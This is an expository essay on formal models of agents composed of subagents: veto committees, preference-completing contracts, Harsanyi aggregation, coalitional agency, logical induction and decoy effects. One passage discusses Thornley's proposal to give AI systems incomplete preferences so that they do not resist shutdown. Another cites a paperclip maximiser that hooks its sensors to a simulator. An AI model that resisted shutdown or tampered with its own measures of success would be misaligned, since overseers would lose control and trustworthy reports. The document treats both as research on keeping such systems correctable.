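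But redescribing the options can make any choices look consistent, as it could with Allais's subjects. If "contract A after no swaps" and "contract A after three swaps" were different options, the professor's preferences would never form a cycle. Even a single utility function that counted her swaps would then fit her choices, though she would still be losing money.

### A contract between the members

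In his 2019 essay, Wentworth held that an agent with gaps need not waste anything. He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that a veto committee has a reason to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. They imagine sharing pizzas that have these utilities for each of them:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
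| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David get random offers to swap their pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function can represent these joint preferences. It would have to treat the pairs they disagree about as ties, so mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni. Mushroom would then equal pepperoni, which contradicts their shared preference.

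Before any offers arrive, the two could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. John would allow trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David would allow trades from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee would then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But David might lose out if offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have the two draw random numbers when they sign to decide whether each veto is dropped, and set the probabilities so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same.

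For example, suppose that over 80 evenings they expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni, with one chance each evening. The expected results are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total utility | John's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
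| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

With the random contract, 20 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni pizzas, and both members expect to gain. If the draw goes against David, the committee has a complete ranking. If he keeps his veto, the only remaining gap in its ranking is between anchovy and pepperoni, which a utility function can represent as a tie.

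Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract exists whenever an agent prefers B to A but cannot compare either of them with C. An agent with no three options like these already has a utility function, if we treat any options it cannot compare as equally good. They conclude that every agent except a utility maximiser has a reason to change.

Whether the contract is an improvement depends on how the agent compares gambles. On any single evening, the contract replaces mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni, and the committee prefers neither change. The contract is better only in the overall chances it gives of each topping. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that we should go by the overall chances in such conflicts. For John and David, this follows from expected utility, since each of them gains in expectation. An agent whose preference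 gaps do not come from members with utility functions would need a separate argument for going by the overall chances.

### What the contract assumes

The members must have similar beliefs about which offers will arrive. Suppose David still expects 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 to swap anchovy for pepperoni, but John expects 60 of the first and 20 of the second. Let j and d be the probabilities that John and David give up their vetoes. David expects to gain 40j − 60d, and John expects to gain 40d − 60j. These gains can't both be positive, so no contract of this form appeals to both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the two could perhaps make up for this by betting on their disagreement.

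The members also consider only the next swap when an offer arrives, even though they think about many future swaps when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent for a single agent, but it makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the agent's preferences in advance. Members who looked ahead while trading might accept a mushroom pizza because they hoped to swap it for sausage. The value of each pizza would then change as time ran out or news arrived, and the contract would have to specify how to respond to these changes.

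If some offers will certainly never arrive, completing the preferences may make no difference, so the agent has no reason to do it. The committee's members must also be able to reach a deal and keep it, which is a problem for any theory in which selves bargain.

### Can an agent keep its gaps?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they won't resist shutdown, a plan that could fail if such systems tend to complete their preferences. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he blames the losses on the short-sighted use of vetoes. He suggests instead a rule he calls Caprice, under which the agent never follows a sequence of swaps if another available sequence leads to an outcome that every member ranks at least as high and some member ranks higher. The agent can choose freely among the remaining sequences.

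Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know they can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If each can veto a swap, they refuse the first one and miss out on pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Under Caprice, they can't keep the mushroom pizza, because both prefer pepperoni. They take the anchovy, and may then either stop or continue to pepperoni. This avoids the loss, even though they still have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

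Thornley adds that an agent too short-sighted to use this rule wouldn't know what it had missed, so it would have no reason to change. Its designer might have a reason to change it, but not always. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have led to something better than A, and half the time, choosing A would have led to something better than B. The agent then misses out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is, so the designer can't reduce the risk by making it always choose A or always choose B.

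Wentworth replied that even a far-sighted agent seldom knows which offers it will get. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain offer as a lottery. If there is a chance r that an offer of pepperoni will follow, and the committee would take it, then accepting the anchovy is worth 3 − r to David and 1 + 2r to John. Keeping the mushroom pizza is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. When r is at least 1/2, Caprice requires them to accept the anchovy. When r is lower, they disagree and either choice is allowed.

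*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Petersen, proves the more general result that an agent can avoid dominated plans, even under uncertainty, by working backwards from later choices and following a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent considers the plans acceptable to it at each point and excludes any that was strictly dominated earlier by another of them.

The two sides still disagree, and a small example shows why. A fair coin decides whether John and David get a mushroom pizza, which they can swap for anchovy, or an anchovy pizza, which they can swap for pepperoni. After the toss, the committee has no preference about either swap. Before the toss, the expected utilities are:

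| Plan | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only the swap to anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only the swap to pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Wait for the toss, then choose at random | 2.25 | 1.75 |

For both members, accepting both swaps is better than refusing both or waiting and choosing at random. To be sure of avoiding these worse plans, the committee must decide before the toss to accept only the anchovy swap, only the pepperoni swap, or both, and then stick to that decision. But an agent with complete preferences would follow the first plan if it had David's ranking, the second if it had John's, and the third if it had the ranking in the contract. More generally, if the members have the same beliefs and can randomise, any undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

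A comment on Petersen's article objects that the agent seems to pick a plan at the start and then act as if its preferences were complete, and that its behaviour is what matters for shutdown. Petersen holds that the agent's preferences permitted several plans and required none of them. Similarly, a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water must still walk towards one of them. If it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay.

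Thornley and Petersen are right that an agent can avoid waste without adopting one complete ranking in advance. But someone who sees only what the agent does in a single decision problem may be unable to tell it from a utility maximiser. The two sides disagree about whether a preference consists in what the agent actually does or in what it would have been wrong not to do.

Offers that the agent never considered raise a further problem, because its original plan does not cover them. Petersen proves a limit on how far such surprises can fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose the options fall into separate classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but never options from different classes. The mule might rank bales of hay by size and buckets of water by size, but be unable to compare hay with water. Its choice between the best bale and the best bucket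 will then stay arbitrary, however many surprises it meets. This result does not guarantee that John and David's gaps will remain, because their pizzas do not fall into separate classes. They can compare sausage with both mushroom and anchovy, but can't compare mushroom with anchovy.

### Members with different beliefs

Wentworth ended his 2019 essay by conjecturing that, under uncertainty, a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers can represent any system that wastes nothing, even one whose preferences depend on its history. He called this a wide-open problem.

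Theorists have already solved part of this problem, the case of incomplete preferences. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane with showing how to represent such preferences by a set of pairs, each consisting of one credence function and one utility function. One act is at least as good as another when every pair gives it at least as high an expected utility. Nau derives a simpler version for finitely many states and outcomes, but to do so he has to strengthen the usual axiom that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world. According to *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019), the versions in which only credences or only utilities vary hold for a much wider range of prizes than the version in which both vary.

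Differences in belief also make it harder to combine the members into one agent. Suppose both members give cheese a utility of 0 and sausage a utility of 1. One has credence 0.8 in rain and values mushroom at 0.2, while the other has credence 0.2 in rain and values mushroom at 0.8. If the committee ranks acts by the average of their expected utilities, it will behave like an agent with credence 0.5 in rain who values mushroom at 0.32 if it rains and 0.68 if it stays dry. The committee's value for mushroom therefore depends on the weather, although neither member's does. A contract between the members could therefore make the committee's preferences complete without making it an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

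The rest of Wentworth's conjecture still appears to be open. Nau's theorem assumes transitivity and independence, whereas Wentworth hoped to assume only that a system wastes nothing. Petersen argues in the opposite direction, showing that an agent with a set of utility functions can avoid waste, and the results cover only agents with a single credence function.

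## When do parts of an agent count as selves, and how could they act as one?

McGarvey's method can fit a committee of 90 to an agent's choices among ten options, but this doesn't show that the agent has 90 selves. A part needs some further feature to count as a self.

Internal consistency is the least demanding candidate criterion for selfhood. The AI researcher Richard Ngo defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. Consistency is a matter of degree, so the number of selves depends on how much consistency we require. A strict standard gives many small selves, each perhaps covering a person's beliefs and desires about a single object, while a looser one might count a whole political ideology as one self. Consistency alone also can't distinguish selves from fragments, since both of Lewis's maps of Princeton were consistent but neither included any aims.

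### Tools and rivals

Suppose someone differentiates f + g by finding the derivatives of f and g separately and adding them. The subroutines that find each derivative are tools, with no aims beyond that job. Now suppose the person hopes for a large answer and relies more on whichever subroutine gives pleasing results. If the one for f overestimates, the person may start using it for g as well. The person's habits preserve whatever gets their attention, accurate or not, so the subroutine now behaves as if it aimed to stay in use, even though it doesn't plan this.

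Some alignment researchers think that many ordinary values compete for influence in this way. They describe a vegan who also wants to be a good family member, and whose family cooks chicken for Christmas. The two values don't conflict for most of the year, but at dinner the person can act on only one, and the other continues to affect what they do. They may refuse the chicken, feel guilty and be especially helpful for the rest of the visit, or eat it and later donate to an animal charity. This is weak evidence for rival selves, though, because a single agent whose values have diminishing returns would also compensate. Neglecting one value today makes it more worthwhile to serve that value tomorrow.

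Better evidence that a part is a self would be that it acts to change how much influence another part will have. On the morning after a party, the motive to get work done might lead someone to promise not to go out next week. If the motive to have fun concerns only tonight, it won't lead to a similar promise, so one might expect it to lose in the long run. Yet many people keep partying for years, perhaps because their friends keep reviving the motive, or because partying has become part of their identity and the motive now concerns the future too. By this test, Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self is clearly a self, but their short-run selves barely qualify, because each acts only once and has no later influence to protect.

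In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the language model Claude, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for agency, which treats something as an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. An ant colony probably passes, while the crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't. Kulveit is interested in systems where both the whole and its parts pass.

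A reader's comment on the dialogue makes this idea exact by saying that a choice shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the agent's single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Each player's choice can show intent, for example if the player wants the two results to match and believes that the other player will foresee any definite choice and do the opposite. Heads and tails are then worth 0 to this player, and tossing is worth 1/2. But the pair's combined choice can't show intent, because no utility function makes two tosses the pair's single best option. Tossing gives the pair the average utility of the four possible results, so choosing the best of the four outright would be at least as good.

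### Can inner conflict prevent self-deception?

An agent can check whether it has achieved its goals only through its own impressions. A machine built to maximise the number of paperclips might represent its goal as observing lots of paperclips, and could then meet that goal by connecting its sensors to a simulator. People do milder versions of this. Suppose a student who wants to feel successful has a 0.3 chance of getting into a prestigious university if she applies. A place would raise her sense of success by 2, and a rejection would lower it by 3. Applying would therefore change it by 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5 on average, so she protects her self-image by not applying.

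Researchers who see values as rivals suggest that conflict can protect an agent against this kind of self-deception. Suppose the student also wants a friend to think well of her, and knows the friend would despise her for not trying. If being despised has a value of −2 for her, she applies, because −1.5 is better than −2. If a place would do her a lot of good and a rejection would do little harm, wanting her friend's good opinion makes her more successful by her original standard. In one version of the proposal, an agent has several sets of preferences and picks one at random to choose each action, with a higher chance of picking the sets it identifies with more strongly. This hedges against the possibility that its favourite set is a bad guide.

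This is a hypothesis, which its proponents hope to formalise and test. It requires the aims to go wrong in different circumstances. If the student can tell her friend that she applied, she satisfies both aims without applying. The example also doesn't need two selves, because the calculation adds her two aims together, as a single agent could. If an even draw decided between the aims instead, she would apply only half the time. People may also care directly about whether their impressions are accurate, in which case one aim is enough.

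### Dividing a cake

Adding up utilities is also the standard way to combine several agents into one. John Harsanyi proved the main theorem in 1955. Suppose that each member and the whole satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that they all agree on the probabilities, and that the whole is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The utility function of the whole must then have the form

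U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

The indifference condition means that a lottery's value to the whole depends only on its expected utility for each member. Mixing two lotteries averages everyone's expected utilities in the same proportions, so this dependence has to be linear. If the whole also prefers any lottery that every member prefers, we can choose non-negative weights for the members' utilities.

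In 2025 Ngo objected that this leaves too few ways to combine. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and each one's utility is the number of cakes they get. If Alice gets a of the cakes, the combined agent's utility is w × a + (1 − w) × (10 − a), where w is the weight on Alice's utility. When w is above 1/2 Alice gets every cake, and when it is below 1/2 Bob does. When w is exactly 1/2 the combined agent doesn't care who gets them, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to give them all to one person. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to both of its prizes. Whoever lost the toss would also have a strong reason to back out.

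The problem comes partly from the choice of utilities. If each person's utility were the square root of their number of cakes, equal weights would give them five each. Critics point out that even with the original utilities, indifference to how the cakes are divided can benefit both people on average. Suppose Alice and Bob have £12, and each is equally likely to be the one whose cakes cost £1 each while the other's cost £2. If they split the money equally, each gets either six cakes or three, an average of 4.5. If they spend it all on whoever's cakes are cheaper, each gets either twelve or none, an average of six.

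Ngo accepts this arithmetic but argues that such bargains are fragile. Alice and Bob would each gain by lying about costs, and once Bob learns that Alice's cakes will always be the cheaper ones, he has no reason to keep to the deal. Ngo is therefore objecting to the assumption that members will be honest and keep their word, not to Harsanyi's theorem.

One could also give up the independence axiom. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agency, argues that rational agents should be able to commit to fairness even if this violates independence. For example, a combined agent could maximise the product of its members' expected utilities, as John Nash proposed for bargaining problems. Tossing a coin for all ten cakes then has a value of 5 × 5 = 25, while giving them all to Alice has a value of 10 × 0 = 0, so this agent strictly prefers the toss.

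A critic of Ngo's approach thinks that this arrangement would be unstable because the members might pick a leader at random and let it maximise its own utility from then on. With the original utilities, they would lose nothing by this, since each would still expect five cakes. With square-root utilities, a random leader gives each member an expected utility of ½√10, or about 1.58, whereas sharing gives each √5, or about 2.24, so they have a reason not to appoint a leader.

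### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's proposal, coalitional agency, is that selves should combine by agreeing on decision procedures. These should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each self does best by taking part honestly, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a slice. A procedure can also handle situations that nobody foresaw, because it doesn't have to list them all in advance as a complete plan would.

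Ngo suggests combining the selves' beliefs through a prediction market, where selves buy and sell bets and the prices serve as the whole agent's credences. Prediction markets work less well for choosing actions. A self that expects a complicated plan to succeed can profit by betting on any part of it, but to make the plan succeed it has to control every part. Selves should therefore bid for the right to carry out a whole plan, and the winner should receive whatever reward the plan earns. This discourages selves from exaggerating a plan's value, since a self that wins with a bid of 10 for a plan worth 6 will lose 4.

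Neither method suits ultimate values, because no later event reveals which values were correct. For these, Ngo favours a vote by random ballot, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This is meant to encourage compromise. Suppose two selves have half the votes each, and each values its favourite option at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5, and if both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7. But if one votes for its favourite while the other votes for the compromise, the first expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The selves therefore need some way to enforce an agreement to compromise, as with the coin toss. Ngo notes another weakness, that selves could adopt extreme positions at the start to win larger concessions.

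Theorists have worked out parts of this scheme. In the 2024 interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Daniel Filan describes a model developed by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld and others, in which an agent runs an auction among many tiny bidders. Each bidder pays to control an action and keeps the reward. Andrew Critch has shown how utility maximisers with different beliefs can combine efficiently by betting their future influence on their disagreements. For example, suppose two members start with equal weight, and one has credence 0.8 in rain and the other 0.2. If it rains, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. Betting in this way avoids the odd values that result from averaging members' expected utilities when their beliefs differ.

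Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often end up with something like this combination of market, auction and vote. Nobody has proved this claim, which is central to coalitional agency, and Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

Critics doubt that an agent needs selves. A simple chess program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula, so it has clearly separate beliefs and goals and no rival parts. Another objection is that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends. Ngo answers that it stops at parts with very narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second. Such a part could have a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over.

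Ngo replies to the chess example that selves become important when an agent has to form new concepts. A planning part may devise an ingenious scheme while another part has a well-founded hunch that such schemes fail, but can't explain why in the planner's terms. Forcing both into one set of concepts could lose the warning. This is a good reason to keep several bodies of knowledge, but they could be fragments rather than selves, because needing different concepts doesn't by itself give the parts different aims.

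Another of the critics' examples is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that specialise in floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing. It looks and behaves like a single jellyfish, because its members cooperate so closely that we can ignore them when predicting what it will do. If natural selection or training pushes successful coalitions towards such close cooperation, the best coalitions will be those that most resemble a single agent.

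### Many traders, one set of prices

The market for beliefs is the best-developed part of the scheme. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities as it thinks longer. The probabilities serve as prices at which the reasoner must buy and sell shares in the sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

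Each day, a slow process of deduction adds to a finite list of proved sentences. The traders are programs that read past prices and place orders. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents every day after that.

To define exploitation in general, let Wₙ be any assignment of truth and falsity that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved by day n. Let V(n, Wₙ) be what the trader's cash and shares would be worth on day n if Wₙ were correct. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values

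{V(n, Wₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …}

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader's possible losses are finite and its possible gains are not. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them, where "efficiently computable" means that the time the trader needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short account by the same group, presents this single criterion as the source of all the reasoner's good properties.

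A trader can make money without finding out which sentences are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If deduction then proves "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B can be proved. A trader that could repeat this would exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices meeting the criterion exist and that a program can compute them. The program combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the large trader has no profitable trade. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. This trader would profit at any price, because it buys the sentence exactly when the sentence is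 true. The theory therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so if a trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

On any given day, the program has given only finitely many sentences a price above zero. Infinitely many sentences therefore have a price of zero along with their negations, which makes the reasoner's credences incoherent. In the limit they become coherent. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so every price must settle down. And if A and B could not both be true, but the price of "A or B" stayed 5 cents below the combined price of A and B, a trader could buy "A or B", sell A and B separately, and gain 5 cents each time. Logical induction makes precise an earlier hope that every Dutch book against a reasoner would eventually stop working,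 though only for bookmakers who can calculate their bets efficiently.

The reasoner also learns patterns long before deduction confirms them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input. For large enough n, the reasoner will be nearly certain by day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take far longer. But no one can calculate in advance how long the reasoner will need to learn such a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It also doesn't make decisions, and there is no obvious way to direct it toward a particular question.

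We can describe this system as one approximate reasoner whose credences are the prices, or as many traders whose orders jointly determine those prices. The first description is more useful for predicting what the system will believe, and the second for explaining why its mistakes disappear. But it would be a stretch to call the traders selves, since each is only a rule for placing orders, and some of these rules lose money. The traders aren't fragments either, because a trader need not contain a body of beliefs about the world. One might only compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation and buy the cheaper. The case shows how competition can improve incoherent credences, but not how selves with conflicting aims could agree on what to do.

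### Wholes and parts of the same type

Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole is the same type of thing as its parts. A vote does not meet this requirement, because it produces a decision or a contract rather than something that, like the voters, has beliefs and aims. If the whole is also an agent, it can be a part of something larger, and the same theory can describe a person's motives, the person, and the company that employs them.

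Such a theory should also describe how a whole acts on its parts. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit gives the example of a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing, so their utility functions show no conflict with the cult's aims. Yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, whereas a good family can make its members more capable than they would be alone. Markets allow influence in both directions, because traders move prices and gain or lose money as prices change. But Kulveit suspects that markets can't represent enough kinds of relationship, and that weaker parts may lose out. Filan notes that the auction model deals with this last problem by giving every bidder some money, so that an unlucky one can always try again.

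One possible starting point is active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. If someone expects to be holding a cup of tea and isn't, they can drop the expectation or pick up the cup. The brain hardly ever drops some predictions, such as a normal body temperature, so these work as goals. Beliefs and goals are then both predictions, which makes them easier to combine.

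In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model both a whole agent and its parts as probability distributions over outcomes. Each agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. A part benefits from joining a whole if its expected utility is higher under the whole's distribution than under its own. The parts can be combined with a linear pool, which averages their probabilities, or a logarithmic pool, which raises each part's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them across parts, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

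Suppose two parts of a person both strongly favour going out for dinner, but one would otherwise choose a film and the other a concert:

| Distribution | Dinner | Film | Concert | Film-lover's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-lover | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.36 |
| Concert-lover | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.53 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.32 |

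With equal weights, the logarithmic pool makes the film-lover better off than it was alone, and by symmetry the concert-lover gains as much. The linear pool makes both worse off because it amounts to letting a randomly chosen part decide, so each part risks getting what it likes least.

Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never benefit some parts without harming others. They also prove that even a logarithmic pool can't do so for two parts with different distributions if there are only two outcomes. In that case, the pooled probability of the first outcome lies between the two parts' own probabilities for it. The part with the lower probability gains from the increase only if it already favoured that outcome, with a probability above 1/2. The part with the higher probability gains from the decrease only if its probability was below 1/2, so they can't both gain. With three or more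 outcomes, every part can gain, as in the example, though some sets of parts are incompatible whatever their weights.

A whole can also benefit without all its parts benefiting. Suppose the film-lover consists of two equally weighted parts, which differ mainly in the probability they give the concert, about 0.001 for one and about 0.09 for the other. Their logarithmic pool is exactly the film-lover's distribution, so replacing the film-lover with the pair leaves the larger whole unchanged. The film-lover still gains from joining the concert-lover, but the part that gives the concert the lower probability falls from −0.31 to −0.38. This is a precise version of one of Kulveit's worries, that a bargain between agents may sacrifice something inside one of them.

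The theory meets the demand for a single type, but because it uses the same probabilities for belief and desire, it can't describe someone who thinks rain is likely and hopes to stay dry. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution with all its probabilities above zero can be split into any number of distinct parts. Finding such a division is therefore no evidence that the parts exist, just as with majority committees. They apply their theory to the personas of language models, and show that strengthening a benevolent persona while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged can require strengthening an opposed one. They add that these personas need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

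Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) approach the same problem by simulation in *As One and Many*. They built groups of 4, 8, 16 or 100 active-inference agents, which voted on which of three levers to pull. Each lever had its own chance of a reward. They then fitted a single agent of the same type to each group's behaviour, and estimated how consistently it chose the options it preferred. When the group's members were identical, the fitted agent was just like them. When the group always chose the option with the most votes, instead of choosing in proportion to the votes, the fitted agent was much more consistent than the group's members, because their random errors tended to cancel out.

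Conflicting preferences had the opposite effect and made the fitted agent look noisy. Suppose a group has three members, each with a different favourite among three levers. Each member votes for its favourite with probability 0.8 and for each of the other two with probability 0.1. If the group picks a lever in proportion to the votes, it pulls each one with probability (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 1/3. Every member has a clear preference, but the group's choices look random. Waade and colleagues point out that a single agent with no preferences would behave the same way.

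## Can behaviour alone show which model is right?

A group whose three members each want a different lever can pull each lever as often as a single agent with no preference among the levers, so we could not tell them apart from a longer record of pulls. Richer evidence might help, but in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that almost every theory of how people approximate rationality has a rival that fits the same evidence but divides the agent into different parts.

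### A third dish on the menu

A diner choosing between Xi'an noodles and eggplant slightly prefers the eggplant. Then the diner notices a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which resemble the Xi'an noodles but have less interesting spices. The diner isn't going to order the Lanzhou noodles, but now leans towards the Xi'an noodles. Psychologists call this switch a preference reversal, and they call the dish that causes it a decoy.

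The switch seems to break a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this principle, an agent that prefers A to B when only those two are available must not prefer B to A when the menu is longer. Anyone who gives each dish a fixed value and orders the one with the highest value obeys this principle.

But the principle applies to preferences, and we observe only choices. A reversal in what the diner orders violates the principle only if the order reflects what the diner prefers. Aronowitz compares two accounts of the diner that use identical mathematics but differ on whether it does.

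### One model, two readings

The mathematics comes from Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, who study choices between gambles. One gamble might offer an 83 per cent chance of $12 and another a 67 per cent chance of $15, with almost equal expected values of $9.96 and $10.05. A third option, called a decoy, might offer a 78 per cent chance of $10. It is worse than the first gamble on both probability and payoff, but has a higher probability than the second. Adding it tends to draw people towards the first gamble. Adding a decoy with a 62 per cent chance of $13 instead tends to draw them towards the second.

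The agent in the model cannot calculate exactly what a gamble is worth to it, so it relies on two imperfect observations:

- It estimates the value of each gamble as p^α × u(v) + random error, where p is the probability, v is the prize, and α allows for a distorted sense of probability.
- It compares the gambles one feature at a time, noting which has the higher probability and which the larger prize, and is occasionally wrong.

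It then uses Bayesian reasoning to work out the expected value of each gamble given both observations, and chooses the highest.

A decoy matters to this agent because learning that one dish is better than another raises the expected value of the better dish. Suppose the value of a noodle dish to the diner could be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and the diner is sure that the eggplant is worth 5.5. At first, the Xi'an noodles have an expected value of 5, so the diner orders the eggplant. If the diner then learns that the Xi'an noodles are better than another dish drawn from the same range, their expected value rises to 6.67, the average of the higher of two such draws. The diner should now order the noodles, although the diner's tastes have not changed. A diner who has always ranked the two noodle dishes learns nothing from the menu, so the decoy has no effect, unless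 the ranking had not come to mind before.

In simulations, an agent that uses both observations earns more on average than one that relies on a noisy calculation alone. After Howes and colleagues adjusted the two kinds of error and α to fit an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell, the model's rates were within about 1.2 percentage points of the human rates. They conclude that reversals are not evidence of irrationality.

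Aronowitz calls this the structural model. The agent has stable preferences, but the part of the agent that makes decisions has only limited access to them. This makes it an approximate-Bayesian model.

The rival reading builds on Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, which proposes that a person's credence in an event is the proportion of times their internal model of the world would produce it. In a toy example, a small network generates rooms that may contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. If we require the room to have a sink, the network produces a stove with probability 0.56. That is its credence in a stove given a sink, though no part of the network stores the number. Icard compares this to a Galton box, where balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in roughly a bell curve, even though the box contains no copy of the curve.

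Aronowitz extends this idea from credences to preferences and applies it to the agent that Howes and colleagues describe. The diner's preferences are then no longer a hidden ranking from which the diner draws samples. They are the diner's disposition to produce those samples. Every equation stays the same, but the verdict on the diner's rationality changes:

| | Structural reading | Dispositional reading |
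|---|---|---|
| Do the preferences obey the independence of irrelevant alternatives? | Yes | No, or the question does not apply |
| Does the agent choose as well as its information allows? | Yes | No |
| Do its choices always reflect its preferences? | No | Yes |

An ideal agent would pass all three tests. The dispositional agent fails the second because nothing is hidden from it. An observer who drew unlimited samples could in principle extract the ranking implicit in the disposition and then choose more consistently than the agent does.

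An agent's choices also don't show how many samples it takes. One of Icard's decision rules is to draw several samples and give the answer that comes up most often. Suppose an agent is asked whether a room with a sink has a stove. If its propensity to sample yes is 0.56, it will answer yes 56 per cent of the time if it draws one sample, 59 per cent if it draws three and 89 per cent if it draws 101. An observer who sees it answer yes 59 per cent of the time can't tell whether it draws three samples with a propensity of 0.56 or one with a propensity of 0.59.

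Economists often assume that an agent's choices only look random because the observer lacks information. In many of the models surveyed in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the agent always takes the best action but knows things that the observer does not. For example, a diner who orders noodles on cold days and eggplant on warm ones would seem to choose at random to someone who didn't know the weather.

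### Ideal theory, the brain and simplicity

Aronowitz thinks the theory of ideal rationality can't tell us where an imperfect agent's preferences are, because it only covers which choices an agent should make in which situations. A Dutch book argument, for example, counts against any internal process that leads an agent to accept the bets, whatever it consists of.

Some arguments in ideal theory seem to concern inner states, but Aronowitz's reply to one of them implies that it too is about what the agent could do. The argument comes from the philosopher James Joyce, who imagines an urn containing coins of every possible bias, in unknown proportions. He argues that a precise credence of 1/2 in heads contains too much information for a coin from this urn, even if it is right for an ordinary coin. Aronowitz replies that for an ideal agent, a credence contains more information only if it allows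 the agent to act differently in different situations.

We might instead prefer whichever reading brings the agent closer to ideal rationality. For credences, we can at least measure closeness as a numerical distance. For preferences and choices, we would have to decide whether it is worse to have preferences that conflict with each other or to make choices that conflict with one's preferences, and any weights would be arbitrary. Even with agreed weights, favouring the reading that makes people more rational would prejudge how rational they are, which is one of the things we are supposed to learn from these models.

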